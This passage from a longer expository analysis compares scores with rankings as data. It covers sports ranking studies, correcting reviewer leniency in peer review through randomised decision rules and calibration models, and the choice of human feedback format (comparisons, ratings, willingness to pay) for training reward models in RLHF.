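3. Train one model on the order alone and another on the order plus the distances. Enter the order as a separate input, and allow different weights for small, medium and large distances.
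4. Compare the two on the held-out data. The average of −log₂ of the probability given to the right answer measures the difference in bits. If the project will end in a decision, compare the cost of the mistakes as well.
5. Repeat with half the training data. If the distances help only with the full set, more data might make them more useful still.

If the distances don't improve the predictions, conversion is harmless for that target, with that kind of model and about that much data. A small benefit can go undetected in a small test set, so the analyst should also calculate how large a benefit the test could have missed.

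Barrow, Drayer and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking rankings*, compared two versions of each of eight methods for ranking sports teams, one using only wins and losses and the other using score differences. They took 222 seasons of professional basketball, baseball, college basketball and college football, divided each season's games into twenty parts, and predicted each part from the rest. In both college sports, the versions with score differences were usually more accurate.

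Barrow and colleagues did not enter wins as a separate input, so a poor result for score differences could have been due to clumsy methods. A good result is harder to attribute to the methods, and it shows that winning margins in those sports contain usable information about which team is stronger, whereas in the model of Xu, Zhang and Wang they would contain none.

An analyst who decides to convert should still keep the original ratings, in case a later decision needs them.

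## Ratings from people who use the scale differently

One person's 8 can mean the same as another person's 6. This difference in how raters map quality to numbers is called miscalibration. Asking the same person again reduces the noise in their answers but not their leniency. A ranking removes the effect of leniency, so many people who collect scores from different raters keep only the order.

### The case for keeping only the order

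Suppose each item i has a true quality x_i, and rater j gives it the score f_j(x_i). We know only that f_j is increasing, which means that rater j always scores a better item higher. One rater may add a point to everything, while another scores most items around 7.

Two reviewers with the same opinion of a set of papers but different functions would score the papers differently but put them in the same order. The invariance argument is that an analyst who knows nothing about the functions seems to have no reason to treat the two sets of scores differently, and that a rule that gives the same answer after every order-preserving change to a rater's scores can use only the order within each rater's scores.

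An alternative is to estimate how lenient each rater is and correct the scores. John Langford, program chair of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2012, reported that the organisers tried this and generally found it "significantly harmful". The papers reviewers received varied more in quality than the reviewers did in strictness, and each reviewer had only a few papers, so a low average could mean either a strict reviewer or weak papers.

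Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, quote Langford's verdict and agree that simple corrections often fail. They assume nothing about the functions except that they are increasing, but still reject the conclusion that only the order is useful.

### A rule that always beats a coin toss

In the basic case, two reviewers each score one of two papers, and a fair coin decides who gets which. A ranking of one paper contains no information, so anyone who relies on rankings has to guess which paper is better and will be right half the time.

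Picking the paper with the higher score can be no better than guessing. Suppose two reviewers each score a different paper, and all qualities lie between 0 and 1. One reviewer reports quality exactly, and the other adds 1. The second reviewer's paper always gets the higher score, but it is the better paper only half the time.

Any other deterministic rule, unless it differs only in how it settles ties, must pick the lower-scoring paper for some pair of scores. If both reviewers have the same function and would give the two papers those scores, the rule is wrong for at least one of the two assignments. It is then right at most half the time, so no deterministic rule beats a coin toss in every case.

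A randomised rule does. Wang and Shah pick the higher-scoring paper with probability

(1 + w(gap))/2,

where w is any strictly increasing function with values from 0 up to, but not including, 1. One choice is w(x) = x/(1 + x).

To prove that this works, let paper 1 be the better one. Write G(d) for the probability that the rule picks a paper whose score is ahead by d, with d negative if the paper is behind. G is increasing, and G(−d) = 1 − G(d). The better paper's lead is

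a = f₁(x₁) − f₂(x₂) if reviewer 1 gets it, and

b = f₂(x₁) − f₁(x₂) if reviewer 2 gets it.

Adding the two and rearranging gives

a + b = [f₁(x₁) − f₁(x₂)] + [f₂(x₁) − f₂(x₂)].

Both brackets are positive, because each reviewer would score the better paper higher. So a > −b, and therefore G(a) > G(−b) = 1 − G(b). The two assignments are equally likely, so the rule is right with probability [G(a) + G(b)]/2, which is more than 1/2.

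Suppose a lenient reviewer would give the better paper 0.9 and the worse one 0.7, and a strict reviewer would give them 0.4 and 0.2.

| Who gets the better paper | Its score | Score of the worse paper | Chance that the rule is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient reviewer | 0.9 | 0.2 | 70.6% |
| Strict reviewer | 0.4 | 0.7 | 38.5% |

With w(x) = x/(1 + x), the rule is right 54.5% of the time on average. The gap between the scores is 0.7 when they give the right order and 0.3 when they give the wrong one, so the rule is more likely to follow the scores when they are right.

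The invariance argument is flawed because someone who doesn't know the functions can still use a rule that takes account of the gaps between scores. The coin toss determines who gets which paper but doesn't change the functions, whatever they are, and the better paper's lead when it scores higher is always larger than any lead the worse paper can have.

### Guessing the larger of two numbers

The rule is closely related to a puzzle that Thomas Cover published in 1987, a version of the two-envelope problem. Bob writes two different numbers on two cards. Alice turns over one card at random and has to guess whether its number is the larger one. Cover found a way for her to do better than chance, although that seems impossible. She draws a random threshold, for instance from a normal distribution, and guesses "larger" if the number she sees is above it.

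*Guess the Larger Number* (Gnedin, 2016) explains why this works. Alice is right half the time if the threshold falls above or below both numbers, and always right if it falls between them. She therefore wins with probability 1/2 + p/2, where p is the probability that the threshold falls between the numbers.

In the example with two reviewers, subtracting the strict reviewer's score from the lenient one's gives 0.7 if the lenient reviewer has the better paper and 0.3 otherwise. The analyst sees one of these numbers at random, and guessing that it is the larger number is the same as guessing that the lenient reviewer has the better paper. Wang and Shah's rule is equivalent to drawing a random threshold that falls between 0.3 and 0.7 about 9% of the time, which raises the chance of a correct guess from 50% to about 54.5%. The analyst doesn't need to know which reviewer is lenient, because subtracting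 in the other order leads to the same choices.

Gnedin also shows that Bob can make Alice's advantage as small as he likes, though never zero. Bob can do this even with two numbers a fixed distance apart, by placing the pair at random within a much wider range. So reviewers' scores offer little help when strictness varies far more between reviewers than scores vary with quality.

### More reviewers and more papers

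Wang and Shah extend the rule to A/B tests, in which each of many people rates one of two designs. They show that comparing average scores, comparing medians and counting pairwise wins can all do no better than a coin toss, however many people take part. One person who adds an enormous amount to every score can decide which average is higher. Wang and Shah instead pair each rater of one design with a rater of the other at random, apply the randomised rule to each pair, and take a majority vote. This beats a coin toss for any set of increasing functions.

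The failure of averages depends on extreme functions, though. Suppose leniency and noise together have a standard deviation of 1, and the designs differ by 0.2. With 500 ratings of each, the better design has the higher average 99.9% of the time. Someone with reason to think no rater is that extreme should use the averages.

For longer lists, Wang and Shah consider reviewers who each score two papers. Their method starts from any order that agrees with all the reviewers' comparisons, then moves down the list. Where two neighbours could be swapped without contradicting a comparison, it takes a score for each from different reviewers and uses the randomised rule to choose their order. If every true order is equally likely beforehand, this method finds the exact order more often than any method that uses only rankings. In their simulations, the improvement shrank as the list grew, because the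 method only swaps neighbours.

### How useful the rule is

The theorem guarantees only that the rule does better than chance, and the margin depends on w. If the reviewers in the example used a scale from 0 to 100, the gaps would be 70 and 30, and with the same w the rule would be right 50.5% of the time instead of 54.5%. A w that rises steeply between 30 and 70 would bring this close to 75%, but choosing it requires knowing roughly where the gaps lie, which the theorem does not assume.

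Protecting against extreme reviewers also reduces accuracy when reviewers are well calibrated. In Wang and Shah's simulations of two papers, the rule with w(x) = x/(1 + x) made about a quarter fewer errors than a coin toss when both reviewers reported quality exactly. It was still wrong nearly four times in ten, although picking the higher score would always have been right. When one reviewer added 1 to every score, the rule made 9% fewer errors than a coin toss.

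The random assignment is essential. If the strict reviewer always gets the better paper, the rule in the example is right only 38.5% of the time. Conferences match papers to reviewers by topic, so the assignment is far from random. An organiser could still choose two reviewers who are both suited to two papers and toss a coin to decide who reviews which paper.

Wang and Shah also exclude quick online tasks, where people's scores may disagree with the rankings they would give directly, and where rankings are often faster to collect. Their theorem compares scores with the order of those same scores, so it provides no reason to prefer ratings to direct comparisons. It adds to the data-processing inequality by showing how to gain from keeping the scores without knowing anything about the raters' scales.

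### When seeing the numbers does not help

In the secretary problem, an employer meets candidates in random order, must accept or reject each one on the spot, and succeeds only by hiring the best. The employer knows only how each candidate ranks among those seen so far. The game of googol is the same problem with numbers that an opponent chooses and writes on cards, so the player sees actual values.

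With two cards, this is Cover's puzzle, and the values always help a little. With more than two, Silverman and Nádas obtained negative results in 1992, and Gnedin (1994) resolved the question in *A Solution to the Game of Googol*. For any number of cards above two, he constructed random values for which the best possible rule uses only the ranks, so seeing the values doesn't help the player.

The difference arises because, with two candidates, accepting the first and waiting for the second each succeed half the time, so even a faint hint is useful for breaking the tie. With three, accepting the first succeeds a third of the time, while rejecting the first and taking the next one who is better succeeds half the time. A faint hint that the first candidate is good isn't enough to make accepting them the better choice.

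In another example, from Gnedin's 2016 article, Bob writes 52 numbers on cards and deals them into two piles. Alice looks at one pile and guesses whether it contains the highest number. Seeing the numbers helps her if the piles are the same size, but if they aren't, Bob can choose numbers that leave her no better strategy than betting on the bigger pile.

*Online Ordinal Problems* (2022) proves a broader result for tasks in which items arrive one at a time and only their order matters. For any ε > 0, every such task has inputs for which using the numbers improves on using only comparisons by a factor of at most 1 + ε.

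These results don't contradict Wang and Shah's theorem about longer lists, because in that setting the comparisons leave exact ties between neighbours that could be swapped. In a real conference, something else usually favours one of the two papers slightly, and a small gap between two reviewers' scores may not change the decision. But real reviewers don't choose their scales to mislead the analyst, so their scores may be far more useful than the worst case suggests.

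### Converting scores within each rater

The Canadian Institutes of Health Research used each reviewer's ranking of applications to award grants from 2014 to 2017. *Ranking versus rating in peer review of research grant applications* (Tamblyn, Girard and colleagues, 2023) analysed the 3,156 applications. In the first phase, each reviewer graded 5 to 20 applications, then adjusted the resulting order and broke any ties. The agency turned the ranks into percentiles, which it averaged across reviewers.

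Reliability here is the share of variation that reflects differences between applications rather than disagreement about the same application. In the first phase, which assessed the applicants, it was 0.54 for scores and 0.59 for ranks. In the second, which assessed their research plans, it was 0.25 for scores and 0.38 for ranks. Removing differences in leniency may explain part of the improvement, but reviewers could also reconsider their order when ranking, and 84% had at least one tie to break in the first phase. As with the experts on Chinese painting, greater agreement does not necessarily mean greater accuracy.

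Tamblyn and colleagues note that the percentiles assume an equally good mix of applications for every reviewer. Someone with ten excellent applications still has to put one of them last. Subtracting each reviewer's average score relies on the same assumption, and a short calculation shows when that is worthwhile. Suppose reviewers get k papers each at random, one reviewer's scores have a standard deviation of s, and leniency varies between reviewers with a standard deviation of b. For two papers with different reviewers, subtracting the averages makes the comparison more accurate only if

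b > s/√(k − 1).

*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives typical workloads of 80 proposals per reviewer at the Swiss National Science Foundation and 5 papers per reviewer at a computer science conference. With 80 items, the correction helps if b is more than 11% of s, but with 5, b has to be more than half of s. This fits Langford's experience, since the correction can easily add more error than it removes when each reviewer has so few papers.

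*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) simulates a conference whose reviewers judge short summaries before reading the best papers in full, and measures how much of the list of accepted papers would stay the same with new readers. When the variance in reviewers' leniency was half the variance in quality, the figure was 73% if twenty readers ranked each summary in a set of ten, 68% if ten readers scored it, and 74% if twenty did. Ranking looks better mainly because it takes less time in the model, whose hours imply 15 minutes to score a summary and 6 to place it in a ranking. The Mechanical Turk workers took about as long to make a comparison as to give a rating, so a conference should check those times before relying on the result.

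### Estimating each rater's leniency

Subtracting averages ignores the fact that several reviewers usually read the same paper. If a reviewer scores five papers low and other people score those same papers high, strictness is a better explanation than a weak batch. The standard model, which the Swiss foundation uses, is

score = quality of the item + leniency of the reviewer + noise.

The NeurIPS conference (formerly NIPS) has used a similar model since 2002. John Platt wrote the first version while he was an area chair, one of the people who oversee reviews and recommend decisions. According to *reviewer calibration for nips* (2014), area chairs see the corrected scores alongside the original ones. The model is fitted by regularised least squares, which reduces the error from small batches by pulling each estimate of leniency towards zero unless the data clearly support a larger value.

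The model corrects only for a constant shift in each reviewer's scores. If one reviewer uses the whole scale and another stays between 4 and 6, the model needs a second parameter for each reviewer's spread, which takes more data to estimate. The items reviewers rate must also overlap enough to link all the reviewers, just as comparisons need a connected graph. In an A/B test where each person rates one design, nobody can estimate individual leniency from the scores alone.

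### Giving everyone some of the same items

An organiser can create the overlap deliberately by asking every reviewer to score a few of the same papers. Differences between the reviewers' averages on those papers can't come from the papers' quality. If quality varies as much as the noise does, one paper scored by both of two reviewers gives as much information about their relative leniency as having each score two different papers. This requires extra reading, and the shared papers have to span the range of quality if reviewers differ by more than a constant shift.

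Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* that the review process has to be designed to make scores comparable between groups of reviewers, though they don't test shared papers. They examined 50,289 submissions to ICLR, another machine-learning conference, and found that a paper's topic helped predict its acceptance even after they accounted for its score and year. Among 2026 papers with an average score of about 5, the median gap in acceptance rates between pairs of topics was 6.2 percentage points.

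Part of that gap is chance. If every topic had 100 such papers, each with a 30% chance of acceptance, the median gap would still be about 4.4 points. The remaining differences don't prove that reviewers are miscalibrated, because area chairs also read the written reviews and may know things that aren't reflected in the scores.

### Asking for scores and rankings

Scores and rankings from the same reviewer can disagree. In *A new approach to grant review assessments*, Gallo, Pearce and colleagues (2023) explain that reviewers may score each proposal against a different group of others, whereas ranking forces them to compare the proposals directly. Gallo and colleagues recommend that reviewers score first and then rank their favourites, and they combine the scores and rankings in a single statistical model.

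In one of their invented examples, sixteen judges score three proposals, where lower is better. Eight give 0, 0 and 3, and the other eight give 1, 1 and 3, so the first two proposals tie on average score. All sixteen judges rank the first proposal above the second, but the rankings don't show how close the two are. The combined model puts the first proposal ahead of the second by a negligible amount and the third far behind. However, it doesn't model each judge's leniency separately, so it is better at breaking ties than at correcting harsh scores.

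When area chairs receive rankings separately from scores, each has to decide how to use the rankings, and some may ignore them. *Integrating Rankings into Quantized Scores in Peer Review* (2022) describes a way to adjust each reviewer's scores using that reviewer's own ranking, so area chairs can keep working with scores. On reviews from ICLR 2017, the method reduced error by about 30% compared with the best alternative tested.

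The ranking can also come from the authors. At ICML 2023, authors with several submissions ranked their own papers, which often had different reviewers. The organisers could then adjust the scores as little as possible to fit that order. If an author ranks paper A above paper B but A's average score is 5 and B's is 6, both become 5.5. *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (2024) analysed 1,342 such rankings of 2,592 submissions and found that the adjusted scores had lower error than the originals, especially for authors with many submissions. According to Arbuzov and colleagues, this error is measured against the score a paper would be expected to get from reviewers, so the adjustment does not correct for tastes that all reviewers share.

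The method also relies on authors to rank honestly. ICML adopted it in 2026 for a limited purpose, using the adjusted scores to help identify poor reviews.

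## Choosing a feedback format for training AI on human preferences

Conference organisers use scores and rankings to choose among papers they already have, whereas AI developers use them to train language models that will answer new requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a sample of a language model's responses, and the developer trains a separate reward model to predict how good people would find any response. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model predicts people would find good.

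Most developers collect comparisons and use them to train a reward model, which outputs a numerical score. This works only because people's comparisons vary, and a statistical model can turn that variation into distances between scores. Without that variation, the original argument would apply, and ratings could not be recovered from a ranking.

### How a reward model turns comparisons into numbers

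The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x, where a prompt is whatever the user typed. The chance that somebody prefers y₁ to y₂ is then

P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1/(1 + exp(−gap)), where gap = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

A neural network computes r. As *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes, developers fit it by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting the network until the comparisons that people made are as probable as possible. Each comparison contributes a loss of

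−log P(chosen response beats rejected response).

If many people compare the same two responses, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability of choosing each response equals the share of people who chose it. The amount of disagreement therefore determines the gap between the two responses' scores.

| Share of people who prefer y₁ | Gap in reward |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 75% | 1.10 |
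| 95% | 2.94 |
| 99% | 4.60 |

In practice, most pairs get only one comparison, which can't show how often people prefer one answer to the other, so the network has to pool similar pairs. If people prefer answers with sources about 75% of the time across thousands of pairs, it can learn that sources add about 1.1 to an answer's score. According to *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025), standard RLHF relies entirely on this kind of generalisation to learn how strong preferences are.

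Disagreement is a doubtful measure of how strong a preference is, though. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give the example of two corrections that nearly everyone would prefer, one to an obvious spelling mistake and the other to dangerous medical advice. The Bradley–Terry model assigns both the same large score gap, although the medical correction matters far more. An even split could mean that everyone is indifferent or that half strongly prefer each response. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that some annotators answer without having a preference.

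The size of the gap matters even for a single prompt, because developers usually penalise the language model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Suppose it originally gave two responses equally often, and the penalty has a weight of 1. After training, it should give the better response 60% of the time if the gap is 0.41 and 95% of the time if the gap is 2.94. Without a penalty or any other limit, it should always give the best response, so only the order would matter. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) likewise finds that, in this case, any two sets of rewards that rank the responses in the same order produce the same trained model.

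### Why developers started with comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues strongly influenced RLHF's use of comparisons with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They trained simulated robots and Atari players by showing people pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and asking which was better. People took 3 to 5 seconds on average to answer. The researchers chose comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, though they gave no figures for this. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so that a few mistakes wouldn't shrink large differences in estimated reward.

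"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" reports a test of the two formats in which a program with access to the true reward replaced the human raters. It supplied either the exact total reward for each clip or a comparison of two clips. By the data-processing inequality, comparisons computed from exact totals can't contain more information than the totals themselves. Yet in the robot tasks, predicting comparisons worked much better than predicting totals. In the Atari games, neither format was consistently better.

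Christiano and colleagues suggest that the totals were hard to predict because their scale varied so much. If so, this is another case of usable information, in which discarding distances helped a method that handled them badly. The computer made no errors, so the test provides no evidence about whether people compare more accurately than they rate.

### What comparisons within a prompt leave out

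Whitfill and Slocum argue that RLHF collects the wrong kind of data. They consider a developer who wants the best language model from a limited feasible set, and whose preferences satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility, so a model's value is a sum over prompts. They prove that no algorithm that uses only comparisons of responses to the same prompt can find the developer's favourite model for all such preferences and every feasible set.

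The proof needs only two prompts. Suppose one asks about the dose of a medicine and the other asks for a poem.

1. Model M gives the better answer about the dose, and model N writes the better poem. They are otherwise identical, and no other model is feasible.
2. One developer cares more about the dose and prefers M. Another cares more about the poem and prefers N.
3. Both developers agree about which answer on the dose is better and which poem is better, so they make exactly the same comparisons.
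4. An algorithm that receives the same data from both must pick the same model for both, and one of them gets the wrong model.

Collecting more comparisons doesn't supply the missing information about how much each prompt matters, because the two developers would answer every comparison the same way.

The theorem assumes that a developer always answers the same comparison the same way. If answers varied randomly, as in the Bradley–Terry model, the two developers would contradict themselves at different rates, and enough repeated comparisons would tell them apart. How much the theorem matters in practice therefore depends on the argument about spelling mistakes and medical advice. If people are equally consistent about important and trivial improvements, we can't tell from their errors which improvements are important.

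Ordinary ratings wouldn't solve the problem either. Both developers could rate the wrong dose 2 out of 5 and the right one 5, and do the same for the poems. A quality rating measures how good an answer is for its prompt, so, like a comparison, it can leave out how important the prompt is.

A number isn't strictly necessary either. Someone could ask the developers which improvement matters more, the one to the dose or the one to the poem. Their answers would be ordinal but would still settle the case in the proof. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that, under reasonable assumptions, enough rankings of this kind determine the rewards completely, apart from the choice of zero and unit. The theorem is therefore an argument against comparing responses only within prompts, not against ordinal data in general.

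It also matters only if improving one answer makes another worse. Whitfill and Slocum looked for such trade-offs by tracking 100 held-out examples while they trained a model with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. This fits their argument, but some of the 27% may not be real trade-offs, because mislabelled examples would also get worse as the model improved.

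### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking labellers for their willingness to pay. Labellers see two responses, choose the better one, and write the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. The researchers collected more than 25,000 of these judgements from five labellers, on prompts from the Chatbot Arena website and a dataset by the AI company Anthropic. The money was hypothetical, and some labellers instead valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1. The labellers reported that naming an amount took about 6–10% longer than a plain comparison.

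One of the higher values in the data, 6.34 after rescaling, came from a pair of responses to a question about data structures. One response listed several, and the other was only the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". A value of 0.13 came from two adequate explanations of the term "nuclear family".

Willingness to pay is a graded comparison whose sign shows which response won. The plain comparison can be derived from the amount, so the data-processing inequality guarantees that the amount carries at least as much information. The argument for ratings wrongly assumed that direct comparisons are derived from ratings in the same way.

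The guarantee covers only the sign of the answer the labeller gave. If thinking about money made people choose the wrong response more often, a plain comparison could still be better. The form makes this less likely because labellers order the responses before naming an amount, whereas people in the gambling experiments priced each bet separately. But Whitfill and Slocum did not check whether the form picked winners as accurately as a plain question does. A pilot with planted mistakes would be a cheap way to test this.

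If the winners are equally accurate, the extra time needed to report amounts looks worthwhile. The sign of a small difference keeps about 64% of the information in the full difference, so reporting the amounts without noise would add as much information as collecting up to 57% more comparisons that record only the winner. Very noisy amounts would add much less, and giving them too much weight could produce worse results than ignoring them.

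### Whether the amounts improve training

Whitfill and Slocum modified DPO to use the stated amounts, by fitting the gap in reward to each amount with least squares. They called this version "cardinal DPO" and compared it with ordinary DPO in three experiments.

In the first, two models differed on only three prompts. Labellers compared the responses to each prompt, named an amount for each, and then said which model they preferred overall. Ordinary DPO gives each prompt the same weight, so it favours the model that wins two of the three. With cardinal DPO, one large improvement can outweigh two small ones. Cardinal DPO favoured the labeller's preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO.

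The methods disagreed in 48 cases. The published percentages imply that only cardinal DPO was right in 32 of these and only ordinary DPO in 4. In the other 12, both choices counted as right, presumably because the labeller liked the models equally. That split is hard to explain by chance, so it is good evidence that the amounts were more than noise.

However, the same people supplied both the amounts and the overall verdict. Someone who has just valued three improvements at $10, $1 and $1 may base their verdict on the total to stay consistent. A stronger test would get the overall verdict from people who had never seen the amounts. Whitfill and Slocum also tried several versions of the experiment in a pilot and expanded the one that looked promising, which tends to exaggerate an effect.

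The second experiment used an existing reward model to simulate human preferences. Ordinary DPO received only the sign of each difference in reward, while cardinal DPO received the exact difference. The model trained on exact differences earned 50% more reward, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than the other did after more than 14,000. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that it would be worth collecting the size of each preference even if they could afford only a tenth as many comparisons.

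That conclusion doesn't follow, because the simulation leaves out the noise that made developers wary of numbers. A person's "$5" may mean anything from $2 to $10, whereas the simulated differences had no error. Even setting the noise aside, the experiment supports a factor of seven rather than ten. Christiano and colleagues also used exact values from a computer, and their system learned better from comparisons. Together, the two results show that even exact numbers help only if the training method suits them.

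The third experiment used the real amounts to train a 7-billion-parameter language model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, another language model, judged whether each preferred response was better in substance or in style.

| Measure | Ordinary DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with labellers on held-out pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by the amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
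| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 3.8% | 5.9% |

As Whitfill and Slocum predicted, cardinal DPO did better on important differences and worse on stylistic ones. But 51% is barely better than a coin toss, so neither method had learned much about the labellers' choices. The weight of the penalty for drifting from the original model, which has nothing to do with the feedback format, also affected the results more than the format did. With a lower weight, the agreement in the first row was 50% and 65%. With a higher one, it was 34% for both methods, well below a coin toss.

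Arena-Hard uses a language model to judge whether responses to 500 difficult prompts beat GPT-4's. Win rates of 3.8% and 5.9% are therefore about 19 and 30 wins. If the two results are independent, the difference is about one and a half standard errors, so it could easily be luck. The experiment with three prompts is much better evidence for willingness to pay than the benchmark score is.

Two further checks on the data are also weaker than they look. The Bradley–Terry model assumes logistic noise in judgements of any one pair, but the spread of amounts across thousands of different pairs depends on which pairs people saw. The amounts' failure to follow the logistic distribution is therefore weaker evidence against the model than Whitfill and Slocum take it to be. They also found that cardinal DPO predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than ordinary DPO. A method trained to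 reduce squared error on amounts would do better on this measure even if the amounts contained no information beyond the winner, because it would at least learn their typical size.

### Whether one person's dollar equals another's

The theory behind willingness to pay describes a single developer with a single set of preferences, for whom $5 is worth five times as much as $1, but the dataset comes from five people. A wealthy labeller might offer $20 for an improvement that a poorer labeller, who cares just as much, would value at $2.

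Whitfill and Slocum divided each labeller's amounts by that labeller's standard deviation. They justify this by a theorem that multiplying all rewards by the same positive constant changes nothing. But dividing different people's amounts by different constants changes how much each person's prompts count. If one labeller judged mostly medical questions and another mostly poems, the division would make a typical medical correction count as much as a typical improvement to a poem. This would erase the information the amounts were supposed to add.

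With about 5,000 random pairs per labeller, everyone would see a similar mix of prompts, and the correction would be reasonable, though it would still treat everyone as caring equally about improvements overall. The labellers had no training pairs in common, so nobody could use them to check whether the labellers' scales matched. Several labellers also judged a separate small set, and they agreed about 67% of the time.

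Kaufmann and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing preference strengths only within one person's answers. They designed their method for indirect signs of strength, such as response time, since people tend to answer faster when a preference is strong. The method sorts each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest, so it doesn't have to assume that a given response time means the same for everyone. It then trains the reward model to score the chosen response higher in every comparison, with larger gaps where the annotator answered faster.

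In tests with simulated response times, this method performed as well as the standard Bradley–Terry method while using 61–83% as much data. Formulas generated those times, so real response times may help less. The same approach would work for willingness to pay, where a developer could rank the amounts each labeller gives and ignore the dollar values. The ranking would preserve information about which improvements a labeller considers most important, provided that each labeller judges a broad mix of prompts.

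Collecting preference strengths is also pointless if a later training step discards them. Some training algorithms, such as GRPO, generate several responses to a prompt, subtract the average reward from each response's reward, and divide by the standard deviation. This puts important and trivial prompts back on the same scale. *GOPO* (2026) replaces the rewards with their ranks, because the distances between rewards may be unreliable when the reward model was trained on comparisons. Using ranks is sensible if those distances are mostly guesswork, but a developer who has paid for willingness-to-pay data needs a training method that preserves differences in scale between prompts.

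### Studies that collected both formats for the same responses

Willingness to pay is still a kind of comparison. To choose between comparisons and ratings of single responses, developers need people to judge the same responses in both formats.

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), an early study of this kind, found that ratings and comparisons disagreed about 60% of the time. The study used 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen Mechanical Turk workers rated the responses from 1 to 7, and another thirteen compared the pairs, with ties allowed. Bansal and colleagues combined three people's answers for each item and converted the ratings into comparisons.

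| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner in both formats | 27.3% |
| Tie in both formats | 13.3% |
| Tie in one format only | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Three quarters of the disagreements involved a tie in one of the formats. The two formats produced opposite winners for only 14% of pairs, or about a third of the pairs for which both produced a winner.

Even these reversals may not come from the format, since the two groups contained different people. To measure ordinary disagreement, Bansal and colleagues compared one worker's direct comparisons with the majority of three others, giving half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scored the same way, agreement between the two formats is 63.1%. So the formats disagreed about as much as workers using the same format did. The comparison between formats combined three answers on each side,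 which should have raised agreement somewhat, so the format may still have some effect, but the 60% figure greatly overstates it.

They then trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, this time with judgements from GPT-3.5. For each of 553 new prompts, each reward model picked the best of 64 responses by Alpaca-7B. When people compared these picks with responses from an older OpenAI model, the comparison-trained model's picks won 45.1% of the time, against 39.2% for the rating-trained model's picks and 33.9% for random picks. When people rated the responses instead, the two reward models' picks beat random picks by 4.3 and 5.0 points.

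Bansal and colleagues conclude that each evaluation format favours the model trained in the same format. But when evaluated with ratings, the model trained on ratings led by only 0.7 points, which is too little to support that half of the claim. The model trained on comparisons either won or roughly tied, but its reward model had more data (46,500 comparisons against 24,600 ratings), and the comparisons cost four times as much to collect.

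In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) ran a better-matched test at NVIDIA. Three to five annotators judged each pair of responses. They first rated both responses on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then compared the two, calling one slightly better, better or much better than the other. They could not call a tie, but they could mark both responses as invalid.

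The formats agreed far more closely when the same people judged both responses in one sitting. The strength of preference had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, the annotators still had a consistent preference 45.5% of the time. Some of that consistency surely reflects information that the ratings had lost, but part of it may reflect the instructions, which told annotators to prefer the shorter response if they saw no other difference.

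Wang and colleagues trained reward models on each kind of data, starting from the same language model with 70 billion parameters. The usual Bradley–Terry loss is −log σ(gap), where σ is the logistic function. They added preference strength to it in two ways, with m set to 1, 2 or 3 for the three strengths. The margin version uses −log σ(gap − m), which pushes for wider gaps between responses that people consider very different. The weighted version uses −m × log σ(gap), as if each comparison appeared m times in the data. They tested the models on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score.

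| Training data | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Direct comparisons, winner only | 91.5% |
| Direct comparisons, strength as a margin | 91.5% |
| Direct comparisons, strength as a weight | 92.7% |
| Ratings, then comparisons converted from ratings | 92.9% |
| Ratings, then direct comparisons with strength as a weight | 93.7% |

Ratings and weighted comparisons did about equally well. A model trained on the ratings picked the better response 93% of the time, which it could not have done if the ratings had been meaningless. This contradicts a common view, repeated in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), that people cannot give a meaningful score to a paragraph of text.

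Preference strength added 1.2 points when used as a weight and nothing when used as a margin, so its value again depended on the training method. Filtering the annotations mattered about as much. Wang and colleagues used only the three most similar annotations for each pair and dropped pairs on which even those differed widely. When they used all the annotations and kept the disputed pairs, their best combination's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 92.3%. Removing disagreement also removes the evidence from which a plain Bradley–Terry model would infer strength, which may be one reason stated strengths were useful here.

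All of these differences are small. With about 3,000 test items, each score has a standard error of roughly half a point. Wang and colleagues also picked the best version of each model by its score on the same test. When they removed training prompts that overlapped with the test, their best combination scored 93.3%.

The clearest difference was between language models trained with DPO on direct comparisons and those trained with DPO on comparisons converted from the ratings. The model trained on direct comparisons had an Arena-Hard win rate of 52.8%, against 47.7% for the other. On AlpacaEval, a similar benchmark, the win rates were 40.4% and 32.6%. Both differences are more than two standard errors. But the original model had scored 55.7% on Arena-Hard, so training on either set made it worse on that benchmark. These results give developers who already have ratings a reason to train on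 them directly rather than convert them into comparisons for DPO.

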